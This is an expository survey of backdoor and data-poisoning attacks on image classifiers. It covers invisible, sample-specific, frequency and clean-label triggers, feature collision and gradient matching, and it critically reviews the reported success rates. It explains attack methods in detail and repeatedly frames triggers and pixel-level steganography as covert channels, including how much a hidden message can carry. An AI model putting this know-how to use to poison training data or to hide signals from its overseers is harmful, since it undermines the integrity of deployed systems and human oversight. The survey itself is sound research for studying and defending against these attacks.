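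Gu and colleagues picture the backdoor as two networks, one to classify the image and one to detect the trigger, with a final stage that chooses between their outputs. An attacker who can't change the customer's design has to fit both functions into a single network. The weights they examined suggest that training produces a similar division within that network. Their digit network had filters in its first layer that responded only to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger sticker was present, and the sticker hardly affected the other neurons.

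These neurons kept working after partial retraining. Gu and colleagues kept the network's convolutional layers, replaced the layers after them, and trained the network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9 per cent on ordinary signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger. The network still detected the trigger, but the trigger now only made its answers less reliable, because the retraining had replaced the layers that connected it to a chosen label. A receiver in a covert channel can therefore still detect a signal but no longer connect it to the meaning the sender gave it.

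Ordinary pictures may also resemble a faint trigger by chance. Suppose the trigger moves every value in a 224 × 224 color picture up or down by one brightness level in a fixed arrangement, and the network adds the values that the trigger raises and subtracts those it lowers. The trigger increases this total by 150,528. If the values in ordinary pictures varied independently with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the total would have a standard deviation of about 50 × √150,528 ≈ 19,400, so the trigger would raise it by nearly eight standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between the average totals with and without the trigger, the network would mistake about one ordinary picture in 19,000 for a triggered one.

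On a 32 × 32 picture, the same change raises the total by 3,072, against chance variation of about 2,770. The halfway threshold would wrongly flag 29 per cent of ordinary pictures. Moving each value by four levels would reduce this to about 1.3 per cent. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be alike, so broad patterns occur by chance more often than this calculation suggests, and fine patterns less often. Small pictures therefore need stronger or finer triggers than large ones.

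### Fainter triggers

The simplest way to hide a patch is to make it nearly transparent. If x is the original picture, p the patch and λ its opacity, the altered picture is (1 − λ)x + λp. At 10 per cent opacity, a white patch brightens a black pixel by about 25 levels and a light grey one by much less. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, tested such a patch on 200 classes of ImageNet at a 10 per cent poisoning rate. The patch covered less than 1 per cent of each picture, and the attack succeeded 95.8 per cent of the time. The PSNR was nearly 46 dB, far above the usual threshold, but they describe the patch as still quite obvious on dark backgrounds.

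Li, Xue and colleagues used steganography to hide the trigger, writing the word "Apple" 100 times into the last binary digits of the pixel values. For example, 120 is 01111000 in binary, and replacing its last digit with a 1 makes it 121. The text takes 4,000 bits, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, so the program used all the last digits and then some of the second-last ones. No value could change by more than 3 levels. The hidden bits are the same in every picture, but the changes differ because about half of the digits already have the right value, and which ones do varies between pictures.

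In a test on German traffic signs, the trigger made 93 to 99 per cent of the pictures switch to the target class, depending on the pair of classes. When Li, Xue and colleagues relabelled pictures without hiding text in them, the success rate was between 0 and 2.1 per cent. Wrong labels alone do not produce the effect, so the network must have learned to detect changes of a few levels. The network learned longer texts much faster. It needed 300 passes through the training data to learn a text of 200 characters, which fills only about half of the last digits in a CIFAR-10 picture, and 11 passes to learn one of 600 characters.

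On MNIST, the attack had a high success rate for most of the 90 pairs of digits, but only 68.2 per cent for the worst pair. Li, Xue and colleagues give poisoning rates as a share of a single class. On CIFAR-10, they needed to poison 4 per cent of one class to reach a success rate of 96.6 per cent, which is 200 pictures, or 0.4 per cent of the whole training set.

### A different trigger for each picture

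Many defences search for recognisable patterns that repeat from picture to picture, as the patch and the hidden text do. ISSBA, an attack by Li, Li and colleagues, avoids such repetition by generating a different pattern for each picture. An encoder network hides a short string, such as the name of the target class, as noise spread over the whole picture. The researchers trained the encoder together with a decoder that had to recover the string, and penalised visible differences from the original picture. The attacker then poisons pictures using only the encoder and passes them to the victim, whose classifier never has access to the decoder.

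When 10 per cent of the training pictures were poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time on the 200 ImageNet classes, and accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 85.8 to 85.5 per cent. Poisoning 2 per cent of the pictures still gave a success rate above 95 per cent. On photographs of 100 people's faces, the trigger worked every time.

Li, Li and colleagues tested whether the patterns were specific to their pictures by adding the noise made for one picture to another. On ImageNet, the success rate dropped to 23.3 per cent, so the classifier must respond largely to how the noise fits the picture beneath it. On the faces, however, swapped noise still worked 98.1 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that aligned faces are similar enough for the noise to be interchangeable. Triggers can thus differ in their exact pixel values from picture to picture and still have enough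 in common for a network to learn one general pattern.

The classifier may have learned to recognise the particular string, or it may respond to any trace of the encoder. Hiding a different string in the test pictures would show which. If the classifier recognises the particular string, one encoder could supply many different signals.

ISSBA's changes to an image are large for a trigger described as invisible. The largest change to a single value was about 83 levels, and the root-mean-square change was about 11 levels. A PGD perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 8 levels. Li, Li and colleagues judge that the pictures still look natural. They may be right, because an encoder can put its strongest changes where texture hides them, but their own judgement is weaker evidence than a test on independent observers would be.

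One backdoor attack changes fewer than 1 per cent of a picture's pixels, or at most ten in a 32 × 32 picture, each by a single level. For each picture, a network calculates how likely each pixel is to change. If 1 per cent of all the values in a picture change by one level, the PSNR is about 68 dB. The attack also makes the classifier represent triggered pictures much like clean ones, so the attacker must do more than supply poisoned data.

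### Moving pixels and adding ripples

In *WaNet* (2021), Nguyen and Tran used a small, smooth distortion of the picture as the trigger instead of an added pattern. The picture looks as if it had been printed on rubber and stretched a little. They report that people are poor at recognising such warping and networks are very good at it. A warp can change pixel values more than its appearance suggests. Where the brightness jumps from 50 to 200 at a sharp edge, a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes the value there by about 15 levels.

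The first networks trained on warped pictures had high attack success rates, but they had learned to detect small pixel-level artefacts instead of the distortion itself. These artefacts probably come from the warping program, which has to calculate new values between the old pixels. The networks learned whatever most easily separated the poisoned pictures from the clean ones, which was not what the attacker had intended. A high attack success rate therefore shows that a network has found some reliable signal, but further tests are needed to identify that signal.

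In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) chose the trigger by its spatial frequency. They separated each picture's colour from its brightness, because people are less sensitive to changes in colour, and split the colour into wave patterns of different widths. They then strengthened one medium-width pattern and one very fine pattern by a fixed amount. The resulting trigger is a faint ripple over the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had a PSNR of 40.9 dB, which is a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 pixel levels.

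At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the attack success rate was between 99.2 and 100 per cent on all five image datasets. (The paper's summary gives an average of 98.78 per cent, but the individual results average 99.7.) Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, a visible white block at the same poisoning rate succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time, so a trigger that is easy for people to see is not necessarily easier for a network to learn.

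Wang and colleagues also tried one wave pattern at a time. In the table, two numbers from 0 to 31 identify each pattern, and higher numbers mean finer waves.

| Wave pattern | Success on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Success on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 70.9% | 84.6% | 44.7% |
| (8, 8) | 13.7% | 82.8% | 77.1% |
| (12, 12) | 90.4% | 86.4% | 96.7% |
| (20, 20) | 99.7% | 86.0% | 95.2% |
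| (28, 28) | 99.9% | 87.0% | 98.7% |

Without the attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1 per cent. The figures are uneven, but broad patterns generally made worse triggers and reduced clean accuracy more. This fits the earlier argument about chance resemblance. Photographs contain strong broad patterns, and a network often confuses a faint broad ripple with them. Fine ripples are weak in most photographs, so an equally faint one stands out to the network. This helps the attacker, because people also find very fine patterns hardest to see.

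The table below lists the designs for which both a success rate and a poisoning rate are available. The rates come from different image datasets, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

| Trigger | What changes | Same in every picture? | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly transparent patch | Brightness in one corner | Yes, apart from its contrast | 10% | 95.8% (200 ImageNet classes) |
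| Hidden text | The last one or two binary digits of each value | Same bits, different changes | 4% of one class | 96.6% (CIFAR-10) |
| ISSBA | Noise over the whole picture | No | 10% | 99.5% (200 ImageNet classes) |
| Frequency trigger | Fine ripples of colour | Yes | 5% | 99.97% (CIFAR-10) |

### A thousand triggers at once

Most of these attacks plant one trigger for one target class. With their attack IU, Lin and colleagues planted 1,000 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, one for each class, so an attacker can choose any label at the time of use. They estimate that if this were done as 1,000 separate attacks, with 120 poisoned pictures per class, the poisoned pictures would make up about a tenth of the training set. IU needs far fewer because it gives similar classes related triggers, so the poisoned pictures for one class help the network learn the triggers of others.

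The attacker begins with a surrogate model, a ResNet-18 that somebody else has trained on ImageNet and published. From the surrogate's output for ordinary pictures, a program gives each class a code of 50 ones and zeros, so that similar classes get similar codes. It links two classes if their codes differ in fewer than five places. A graph network, which shares information between linked items, then produces one trigger T for each class c. Lin and colleagues train the graph network to minimise

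0.99 × max(0, 30 − PSNR) + 0.01 × ℓ(g(x + T), c)

where g is the surrogate. The first term is zero if the trigger meets the visibility limit of 30 dB. The second falls as the surrogate becomes more confident that the altered picture belongs to class c, whatever the picture shows. The attacker adds the finished triggers to a few training pictures, relabels them, and leaves the victim to train a new network.

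They compared IU with Univ, an earlier attack of the same kind whose triggers are visible:

| Poisoned pictures per class | In total | Poisoning rate | Success of Univ | Success of IU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.16% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.39% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 8,000 | 0.62% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 11 | 11,000 | 0.86% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The attack's published summary reports success of up to 91.3 per cent with poisoning rates as low as 0.16 per cent, but these figures come from different runs. At a rate of 0.16 per cent, or 2,000 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time. The 91.3 per cent comes from runs with a rate of 0.62 per cent, or 8,000 pictures, and a limit of 30 dB. The paper also reports 92.7 and 93.8 per cent at that higher rate, perhaps because some settings differed. Even 72 per cent is remarkable, since guessing would succeed 0.1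 per cent of the time and two poisoned pictures per class were enough to plant most of the triggers.

Clean accuracy was 69.71 per cent without poisoning and stayed within 0.1 percentage points of that, on average, at the three poisoning rates tested. The success rate was at least 90 per cent for 814 of the 1,000 classes, but below 50 per cent for 45. Fainter triggers worked less well. With 0.62 per cent of the data poisoned, the success rate fell from 93.1 per cent at a limit of 26 dB to 82.0 per cent at 34 dB.

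The links between classes matter most when the triggers are faint. At 30 dB, success was 91.3 per cent with the links and 15.1 per cent without any. At 26 dB, where the triggers are stronger, it was 83.9 per cent even without links. Success at 30 dB also fell, to 77.6 per cent, when the program made too many links by joining classes that were less alike.

IU did much worse on CIFAR-10. Poisoning 0.16 per cent of the training pictures, or eight per class (80 in total), gave a success rate of 23.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On ImageNet, eight per class had given more than 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 having only ten classes, too few for the triggers to reinforce one another. Small pictures also hold less of a faint pattern, as the calculation above showed, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

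Used as a covert channel, 1,000 triggers could in principle carry almost 10 bits per picture. Errors reduce this capacity. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other labels, each picture carries about 8.7 bits at a success rate of 91.3 per cent and about 6.3 bits at 72 per cent.

### Existing sensitivity and trained-in sensitivity

A trigger can work because the network already responds to the pattern, or because training on poisoned pictures taught it to. An adversarial perturbation relies entirely on existing sensitivity, since the attacker finds a pattern that already changes the answer. The word "Apple" written into the last digits of a picture's pixel values relies entirely on training, and the attacker could have chosen any other text. Gu and colleagues point out, in discussing their stickers, that networks are meant to recognise properties of their inputs and treat those inputs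 differently, so a backdoor does not depend on any flaw in how networks handle small changes.

Their traffic-sign results roughly measure the two effects for a visible trigger. In a network without the backdoor, adding a yellow square to the signs lowered accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent, perhaps because the square covered part of the sign. In a network they had trained to mislabel signs with the square, accuracy on such signs was 1.3 per cent, so nearly all the damage came from training.

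Lin and colleagues argue that a faint trigger works best if it follows directions in which the network is already sensitive. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that the network computes just before the class scores. For a small trigger T,

φ(x + T) ≈ φ(x) + J(x)T

where J(x) contains the rate at which each of those numbers changes with each pixel value. As in the linear account of adversarial examples, a trigger that lines up with the large rates in J(x) moves φ much further than a badly aligned one of the same size. Here, though, the attacker fixes the target in advance and uses one pattern for all pictures.

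The argument gives a good reason to design triggers on a surrogate, but the mathematics that Lin and colleagues build on it does not match their results. They give each trigger a score S, which is its average shift in favour of the target over all the other classes, divided by how much that shift varies from class to class. From this they derive a lower limit on success:

attack success rate ≥ 1 − 999 × exp(−S²/2)

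The reported S at 30 dB is 6.19, which would guarantee success on more than 99.99 per cent of pictures, but the measured rate was 91.3 per cent. One fault in the derivation is that it counts any shift towards the target as a success, even if the shift is too small to overcome the correct class's existing lead. It also averages the shift over pictures first, so it does not account for those on which the trigger works badly.

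Their experiments suggest that a network's existing sensitivity to a pattern helps make it a trigger but is not enough. They also designed triggers with two other kinds of graph network, and report that success on the surrogate did not carry over to the victim. Even after the victim had trained on 8,000 poisoned pictures, one network's triggers succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and the other's 0.08 per cent. IU's triggers must have been easy to learn for some reason besides their effect on the surrogate, probably because the triggers for similar classes were consistent with each other.

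Testing the finished triggers on a network of the same design, trained only on clean data, would directly separate the two effects. Any success on that network comes from existing sensitivity, and any additional success on the poisoned network comes from the poisoning. Lin and colleagues do not report this test, so the 72 per cent that they reached with two pictures per class could be partly an ordinary adversarial attack that transfers from one ResNet-18 to another.

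A second attack by Li, Xue and colleagues explicitly combines the two effects. They found the neuron in the second-to-last layer of a trained network that contributes most to the target class. They adjusted random noise until it excited that neuron strongly, then shrank it to make it hard to see. With this noise as the trigger, they trained the network further on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures. Because the trigger already excited a neuron that contributes to the target class, training only had to strengthen the connection. They report that this sometimes took two or three passes through the data, though some versions of the trigger needed more than ten. Their hidden-text trigger had needed between 11 and 300. The comparison is loose because the triggers also differed in strength, but it is consistent with the idea that a network learns a trigger faster if it is already sensitive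 to it.

This advantage depends on the victim's network resembling the surrogate. When Lin and colleagues poisoned two pictures per class, IU's triggers, designed on a ResNet-18, succeeded 79.4 per cent of the time on a larger ResNet but only 5.1 per cent of the time on a vision transformer. With eight poisoned pictures per class, the rate on the transformer rose to 75.4 per cent, so it could learn most of the triggers but needed more examples. ISSBA generates its patterns without tuning them to any classifier's outputs. They worked 99.5 per cent of the time on ResNet-18 and 98.6 per cent on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, but at a poisoning rate more than 60 times IU's lowest.

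## Poisoned images whose labels are correct

A person who checks the labels can catch poisoned pictures that have been relabelled, however faint the trigger is. Nobody can check every picture in a large training set, but a simple program can choose which ones to check. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to score a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned and relabelled. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

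Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem because the attacker perturbs the pictures only slightly and keeps their correct labels. The attacker needs no access to the labelling, and can put the pictures online and wait for somebody to collect and label them. The perturbation can be faintly visible, since people would still label a slightly grainy picture of a bird correctly.

### Making the trigger worth learning

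The simplest clean-label backdoor puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class. Tsipras and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even with a visible corner pattern on a quarter of a class (1,250 pictures), the attack success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. About 75 pictures were enough when they were relabelled.

The loss function explains the difference. If a network gives the correct class a probability p, training pushes that class's score up at a rate of 1 − p. If the network already gives "truck" a probability of 99 per cent for a picture of a truck, the push is only 0.01, and training does little to teach it a trigger in the corner. If a perturbation cuts the probability to 5 per cent, the push rises to 0.95, 95 times as strong. Training then strengthens any weights that can still help to identify the picture as a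 truck, including those that detect the trigger.

Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used a generative network, which turns short lists of numbers into realistic pictures, to move each picture a fifth of the way towards one from another class. The other, which worked better, used PGD to alter each picture so as to maximise a separate, adversarially trained network's loss for the correct label, which the attacker keeps. The researchers limited the change to a Euclidean length of 300 brightness levels, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 5.4 levels, or a PSNR of 33 dB. At this limit, every picture they inspected still matched its label. With 75 such pictures, 0.15 per cent of the training set, the attack success rate was above 50 per cent for half of the classes.

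The explanation was checked by removing the trigger from the poisoned pictures and measuring the network's loss on them as it trained. The loss stayed high throughout, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify the poisoned pictures.

The corner pattern in these tests was easy to see. With a fainter version that changed each pixel value by 16 levels, the attack needed about 300 poisoned pictures. The attacker could use the faint version in the training data, to hide it from people who inspect the data, and the full-strength version later, when nobody is likely to look at the picture. Where the faint version succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, the full-strength one succeeded almost always.

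In the main experiments, the attacker knows the network's design, the training method and the kind of data. The attack was weaker but still worked when the researchers computed the perturbations on a network of a different design, trained on different pictures. Many training programs randomly crop and flip pictures, which is known as data augmentation. This made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but when the researchers copied the trigger into all four corners, augmentation increased the success rate.

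### Imitating another picture's features

A second approach exploits the common practice of reusing a trained network. The user keeps most of the layers as a fixed feature extractor, which turns each picture into a list of numbers φ(x), and trains only a new final layer. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked such a system with a method called feature collision. The attacker chooses a picture c to be misclassified, such as a fish, and an ordinary picture b from the class that should replace the right answer, such as a dog. The poisoned picture is the x that minimises

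‖φ(x) − φ(c)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term makes the network's internal representation of the picture resemble that of the fish, and the second keeps the picture looking like the dog to a person. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

Somebody correctly labels the poisoned picture "dog". To fit that label, training has to move the boundary between the classes so that the picture falls on the dog side. The picture of the fish has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too. Nobody has to alter the fish picture before or after training.

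Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times on a classifier of dogs and fish, each time with a different chosen picture and a single poisoned one. It succeeded every time, even when no pixel value could change by more than 2 levels, and accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. However, the conditions strongly favoured the attack. The final layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poisoned one. The attacker also had to know the feature extractor and its weights, though not the other training pictures.

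When the victim retrained all the layers, one poisoned picture was no longer enough. The early layers changed until the poisoned picture's features looked like a dog's again, while the chosen picture's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the chosen picture laid over it at 30 per cent opacity. This attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time at making a CIFAR-10 network label a chosen bird "dog". The overlay can change a value by as much as 76 levels, so it relies much more on the picture's texture to hide it.

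### Leaving the trigger out of the training data

Feature collision affects one picture chosen in advance, which makes it a poor signalling method. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, adapted it to a trigger that works on new pictures. The attacker picks a source class, whose pictures will later carry the trigger, and a target class. The trigger is a small coloured patch. If s̃ is a source picture with the patch on it and t is an ordinary picture of the target class, the poisoned picture is the z that minimises

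‖φ(z) − φ(s̃)‖², with no value of z more than ε from t

The program uses new source pictures and new patch positions at every step, so the poisoned pictures come to resemble patched pictures in general. They carry the target class's label and, with ε = 16/255, also look like that class. None of them contains the patch, so nobody who inspects the training data can see what the patch looks like.

Saha and colleagues tested pairs of ImageNet classes, retraining only the last layer of AlexNet. The patch covered less than 2 per cent of the picture. With 100 poisoned pictures in the training data, accuracy on patched source pictures fell to 43.7 per cent, from 98.7 per cent in a network without the backdoor. A conventional attack using the same number of relabelled pictures with a visible patch reduced it to 42.4 per cent, so hiding the patch made the attack only slightly less effective. In a classifier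 with 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded 36 per cent of the time with 400 poisoned pictures and 63 per cent with 1,000.

Retraining more of the network weakened this attack too. When the researchers matched features at an earlier layer, accuracy on patched pictures was 50.4 per cent if the victim retrained one layer and 64.6 per cent if the victim retrained three.

Unlike an invisible trigger, the signal in this covert channel is a patch that anyone can see. Its meaning is hidden because the network learned to respond to the patch from secretly poisoned images, and only the sender knows about that response.

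### How much the early results depended on the set-up

By 2020, papers had reported high success rates for several clean-label attacks, each tested under different conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt four of these attacks and changed the conditions one at a time. The table includes the convex polytope attack, which *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) proposed for poisoning networks that the attacker has not seen. The attack places several poisoned pictures around the chosen one, so that the chosen picture's features are a weighted average of theirs. A classifier that labels all the surrounding pictures "dog" should then label the chosen one "dog" too.

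The first column gives success rates under conditions close to the original ones. The other columns come from a common test on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Near-original conditions | Last layer retrained, extractor known to the attacker | Last layer retrained, extractor unknown | Whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
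| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The figures in the last column are close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. A network that is 92 per cent accurate mislabels 8 per cent of pictures. If those mistakes are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, the network assigns each wrong class about 0.9 per cent of the time.

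When the victim used a more common training program with data augmentation, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92 to 51 per cent and that of convex polytope from 88 to 19 per cent. Feature collision succeeded only 7 per cent of the time on a mirror image of the chosen picture, which is a serious weakness for an attacker who wants a real object to be misclassified from any angle. Some of the supposedly clean pictures were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

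Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoning rate at 1 per cent. Success rates changed a lot, with no consistent trend. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor basis for comparing attacks.

The label-consistent attack's result fell from 86 to 1 per cent in the common test, which halved the per-value limit used in the near-original version and changed the network's design and the patch size. Any of these changes may have contributed to the fall, but it still shows that the attack doesn't carry over to a new setting without adjustment.

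### Steering the weights

The attacks based on features fail when a network is retrained because the features change. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead tried to control the direction in which training moves the weights.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a chosen picture of an otter "dog". The easiest way would be to add the otter to the training data with that label, but a clean-label attacker can't. Write g_adv for the gradient, with respect to the weights, that this mislabelled otter would have produced. If a training step changes the weights from W to W − αg, where g is the gradient of the data actually used, then the attacker's loss becomes approximately

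L_adv(W − αg) ≈ L_adv(W) − α(g_adv · g)

It falls whenever g points partly in the same direction as g_adv. The attacker therefore perturbs a few correctly labelled pictures of dogs to minimise

1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖)

where g_poison is the sum of the gradients from the poisoned pictures. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Each picture of a dog then has roughly the effect on the weights that the mislabelled otter would have had.

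The attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, taken from a network trained on clean data, but the victim's weights change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attack can work if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough, but they can't prove that it will persist. In one example they measured, the average cosine between the gradients stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. On clean data it became negative, so ordinary training was increasing the attacker's loss.

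Under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time and feature collision succeeded 1.25 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80 per cent of the time with 0.05 per cent of the training pictures poisoned, or about 640, and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Computing the perturbations took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

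Data augmentation again reduced success, from 100 to 32.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, but the researchers raised it to 91 per cent by including random crops and flips in the calculation of the perturbations. Differences in the victim's architecture were harder to overcome. At 8/255, perturbations made on ResNet-18 succeeded 45 per cent of the time on ResNet-18, 36 per cent on MobileNet-V2 and only 8 per cent on VGG11, an older convolutional design. When the attacker used six surrogates, two of each design, the rates were 49, 38 and 35 per cent. An attacker who does not know the victim's network can thus compensate by using surrogates of each likely design.

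Geiping and colleagues also submitted a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained classifiers without revealing their design. The resulting classifier gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in one run out of five, and ranked that label among its top five predictions in all five runs. This test allowed pixel values to change by up to 32/255 of their range, which many people would notice.

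### A trigger planted by gradient matching

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) combines gradient matching with a hidden patch. Here g_adv is the average gradient over many source pictures that carry the patch and the attacker's label, rather than the gradient for one chosen picture. The attacker also poisons the pictures that have the largest gradients, since these influence training most, and periodically retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data so that it stays closer to the network the victim will end up with. On CIFAR-10, this selection and retraining together raised the attack success rate from 34 to 85 per cent.

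That result required 500 poisoned pictures, or 1 per cent of the training set, and a budget of 16/255. With 100 pictures the rate was 50 per cent, and with 50 it was 25 per cent. Fainter perturbations also cost the attacker a lot:

| Perturbation budget | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% |
| 10/255 | 56% |
| 12/255 | 63% |
| 14/255 | 78% |
| 16/255 | 85% |

Souri and colleagues acknowledge that people can often detect poisoned pictures at the upper end of this range, so the 37 per cent at 8/255 is the fairer figure for an attack that has to pass inspection. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05 per cent of the pictures at 16/255 gave a success rate of 44 per cent and lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 69.8 to 67.8 per cent.

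Under the same conditions, averaged over three architectures, Sleeper Agent succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the older hidden-trigger and label-consistent attacks each succeeded 4 per cent of the time. But Sleeper Agent works better when the attacker knows the victim's design. When the attacker used only a ResNet-18 as a surrogate, success on other designs was about 30 per cent. It was between 42 and 63 per cent with four surrogates that did not include the victim's design, and between 67 and 85 per cent with six that did.

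The poisoned pictures do not have to come from the target class. When Souri and colleagues chose them from all ten classes, the attack still succeeded 42 per cent of the time at a 1 per cent poisoning rate and 67 per cent at 3 per cent. Correctly labelled pictures of frogs, ships and cats can therefore train a network to respond to a patch that appears in none of them.

### Attackers who know less, and triggers in the real world

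Gradient matching starts from a surrogate trained on data much like the victim's, whereas *Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack that requires only representative examples of the target class. The attacker uses these to search for one pattern that makes a surrogate more confident of that class, then adds it to pictures that already belong to the class. The attack altered 0.05 per cent of the training data or less, and its success rate was between 30 and 64 times that of earlier clean-label attacks designed with access to all the data. These ratios are large partly because the earlier attacks rarely succeeded. No success rate can exceed 100 per cent, so an attack that did 64 times worse must have succeeded less than 1.6 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the early attacks' poor results outside their original conditions.

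Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, use real objects as triggers, so the attacker doesn't have to edit any picture after training. They treat poisoning as a form of dataset distillation, which means making a few pictures that train a network much as a larger collection would. Three versions of the attack match the features, the gradients or the trained weights that openly poisoned data would produce. They tested the attack on face recognition and animal classification, retraining only the last layer in some tests and the whole network in others. They report that the clean-label attack outperformed attacks with relabelled pictures when a trigger had to work under varied physical conditions.

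Other recent attacks adapt the idea to more classes and new sources of data. Abbasi and colleagues cite FFCBA, a clean-label attack that, like IU, targets every class. Xiang and colleagues also used a clean-label attack, hiding triggers in artificially generated pictures, and observers who had been warned could not find them. Researchers still describe the attacker's knowledge and the victim's training in different ways, so a high success rate for one of these attacks is weak evidence of how it would do against another victim.

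### Noise that stops a network from learning

The same mechanism can protect data. When Tsipras and colleagues added the trigger to every training picture of a class, the network relied on it completely and failed to recognise ordinary pictures of that class. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposes doing this deliberately, so that people can publish photographs that are useless for training. Artists who use poisoning tools have a similar aim.

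An adversarial example raises the loss, but this method adds error-minimising noise, which lowers it. For each picture xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, a program looks for a perturbation δᵢ within the budget, while also adjusting a surrogate's weights W:

minimise over W the average of [ minimum over δᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ, W), yᵢ) ]

Because the noise identifies the class, the loss soon becomes small, and the weights almost stop changing before the network has learned much about the objects in the pictures. The network then does well on the training set and badly on new pictures, which don't have the noise. The noise can differ from picture to picture or be the same for a whole class, and adding it to a small patch of each picture can be enough to cause this effect.

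*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021) compared such noise from several methods and found it almost linearly separable, meaning that a single layer of weighted sums can sort nearly all the perturbations by the class of their images. A deep network can therefore use them as a shortcut. To test whether this property was enough, Yu generated simple linearly separable patterns without designing them against any network. They worked as well as the computed noise and took a few seconds to make for ImageNet, where earlier methods had taken dozens of hours.

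Such a shortcut can be very strong, and more consistent than most visible features of a cat. The earlier calculation for faint triggers treats pixel values as independent. By that calculation, a fixed pattern that moves every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels would stand out from chance variation by almost nine standard deviations.

Ten such patterns, one for each class, form a ten-symbol code that carries about 3.3 bits per picture, and a network learns to read it through ordinary training. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) extends the finding by computing the noise with only linear classifiers. It also notes that conventional adversarial examples made with 20 steps of PGD do not mislead networks during training the way unlearnable examples do.

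The person who adds this noise needs to know much less about the victim than a backdoor attacker does, because most networks can learn a linear pattern. But they usually have to alter the whole training set, because a network can still learn from any clean pictures it contains. The victim can also defeat the noise by changing the training method. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks still learn from the protected pictures. The perturbations added during that training raise the loss again, so the network has to keep learning. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst such perturbation, which requires a third level of optimisation inside the other two.

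## How much an image can hide, and what survives

A code of ten noise patterns, one for each class, carries about 3.3 bits per picture, and an attack with 1,000 triggers carries almost 10 bits. The receiver sets both limits, because a classifier that returns one label can distinguish only as many messages as it has labels, however much information the picture contains. A decoder that reads the pixels directly can recover far more from the same picture.

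### The ceiling without noise

Suppose the sender may change each value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by −1, 0 or +1. With three options for each of 150,528 values, the longest possible message is

150,528 × log₂3 ≈ 239,000 bits

or about 30 kilobytes, which is roughly 5,000 words of plain English. That is a fifth of the size of the uncompressed picture. A budget of 8/255 gives 17 options per value and raises the ceiling to about 615,000 bits, or half the size of the picture.

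The receiver can read the 30-kilobyte message without the original picture if the two sides agree that the message is in the remainder after dividing each value by 3. A green value of 120 leaves a remainder of 0. To send a 1, the sender raises it to 121, and to send a 2, lowers it to 119. The sender never has to change a value by more than one level, except for some values at the very ends of the range. If the message looks random, the altered picture has a PSNR of about 50 dB.

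Such a message is about 24,000 times as long as the roughly 10 bits that a classifier with 1,000 labels could convey with a single label. A classifier that also reported its probabilities could convey more, but only if the operator passed them on.

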